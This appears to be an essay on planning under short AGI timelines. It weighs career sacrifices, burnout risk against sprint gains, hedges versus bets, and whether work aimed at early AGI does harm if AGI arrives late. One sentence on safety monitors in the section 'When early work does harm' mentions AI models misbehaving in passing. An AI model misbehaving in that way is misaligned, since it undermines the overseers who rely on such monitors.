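People notice a failed prediction but not a book, research field or organisation that someone decided not to start, so this loss is easy to underestimate. In a 2024 post on three-year timelines, Nikola Jurkovic wrote that only things that had to be done before AGI mattered, and that readers should skip intermediate steps where they could. For instance, he suggested that someone planning to spend a year at an unimportant company to build up a CV should consider applying directly to an AI company. Whether that is good advice depends on how much the year would have taught them about the job.

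One reader of *Broad Timelines* found it heartening because they felt too young, or too short of money, to contribute in the next few years. They pointed out that a student can sacrifice a career only once, so they should do it when it counts. Older people also make irreversible choices, such as the former OpenAI forecaster who said on a podcast that he told his wife they should have no more children because the future was too uncertain.

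Jurkovic was more careful about health. He conceded that short timelines might seem to justify working far longer hours, but said people would need to be in good shape well into the takeoff. He thought the habits that suit three years are much the same as those that suit ten. He also recommended imagining possible futures in advance, so that people would panic less if they happened.

The evidence on burnout among safety workers is mostly anecdotal. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz mentions going back to a seven-day week after a holiday and still being behind, which suggests a demanding pace but doesn't show that anyone is burning out. Without good data, simple arithmetic can still show when a sprint would be worth the risk.

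Suppose a researcher works 30% more for 18 months, gaining 0.45 of a year's work, then burns out and loses a full year. They are 0.45 of a year ahead if AGI arrives during the sprint and 0.55 behind if it doesn't. If early and later work count equally, the sprint is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 55% chance of arriving within those 18 months. If early work counts three times as much, the threshold falls to 29%. The AI Futures Project's November forecast would exceed the lower threshold, while Ord's would fall far below it. This calculation also overstates the case for sprinting, because a researcher who burns out shortly before AGI loses the year that matters most.

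### Hedges, bets and a two-sided test

A hedge gives some protection if AGI comes early and does little harm if it doesn't, whereas a bet does well only if AGI comes early and otherwise leaves people noticeably worse off.

| Action | Kind | If AGI comes in 2027 | If AGI comes in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund a government team that tests AI models | Hedge | Officials can get expert advice quickly | The team has tested every new generation of models |
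| Rehearse halting a training run | Hedge | The halt is more likely to work | The company has a procedure for smaller emergencies |
| Build a campaign around the year 2027 | Bet | The warning gets attention in time | Officials discount the next warning |
| Spend a foundation's whole endowment by the end of 2027 | Bet | The money helps when few others can | Nothing is left for later problems |

To decide whether a bet is worth making, let *G* be what it gains over a more cautious alternative if AGI comes early, and *C* what it loses if AGI comes late. With *p* as the chance of early arrival and *m* as the extra leverage of early work, the bet is worth making if

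*C* / *G* < *mp* / (1 − *p*)

With *m* = 3 and *p* = 5%, the loss has to be less than about a sixth of the gain. With *p* = 50%, the loss can be up to three times the gain. A hedge is worth making at almost any *p*, because *C* is close to zero. So people with different forecasts can agree on hedges and will argue mostly about bets.

Under Mowshowitz's November test, a plan should not assume there will be time beyond 2027, but it should include a fallback in case 2027 passes without AGI. Applying the test doesn't require a precise forecast. Mowshowitz argues that the fallback matters because, when progress is exponential, a small error in estimating how fast it accelerates can shift the predicted date a great deal.

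The 23 low-regret measures would clearly be worth having if AGI came late, but they may not help much if it came soon. An agency needs time to hire, a verifiable data centre takes time to build, and none of the measures would by itself stop a dangerous training run. Jurkovic's advice to switch to the few routes that could slow AI down by late 2027 is weaker if AGI comes late. People who follow it need to know what they will do in January 2028, and whether their old employers would take them back.

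Taken strictly, the first half of the test rules out nearly everything. Mowshowitz wants more time because he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. The test is more useful for a field than for one person, because a researcher who works only on next year's models fails it, but the field still passes if other people are training students and writing books.

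### When early work does harm

The usual reply, from Greenblatt, is that work aimed at early arrival does little damage if AGI comes late. The argument holds up well for technical safety, since monitors built in 2027 will have caught real misbehaviour even if they are obsolete by 2035. It also holds for emergency plans, provided somebody keeps them up to date.

The claim that the heuristic does little harm if AGI comes late is much weaker when an action changes other people's expectations or can't be undone. An official who has heard a false alarm will be slower to act on the next one, and a legislature may struggle to repeal a law that has gained defenders. If a couple decides not to have children because they expect AGI soon, changing their forecast later won't make up for that loss.

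The most serious objection is that AI companies use short timelines to justify building frontier models. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that Anthropic and others reason that if AGI is coming soon anyway, careful people should get to the frontier and try to make AGI safe, and that these people then push the frontier forward. Someone replied that AI companies exist to build AGI and would do it with or without a respectable reason. The commenter answered that the reasoning also influences people outside the companies, who fund or support them in the belief that this reduces the risk.

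The reply underrates how much potential recruits care about having a reason to join a company. A safety-minded engineer can choose between several employers, and may join a frontier company only because they think AGI is close. If AGI would otherwise have come in the late 2030s, every engineer who joins for that reason helps bring it forward and leaves everyone else less time to prepare.
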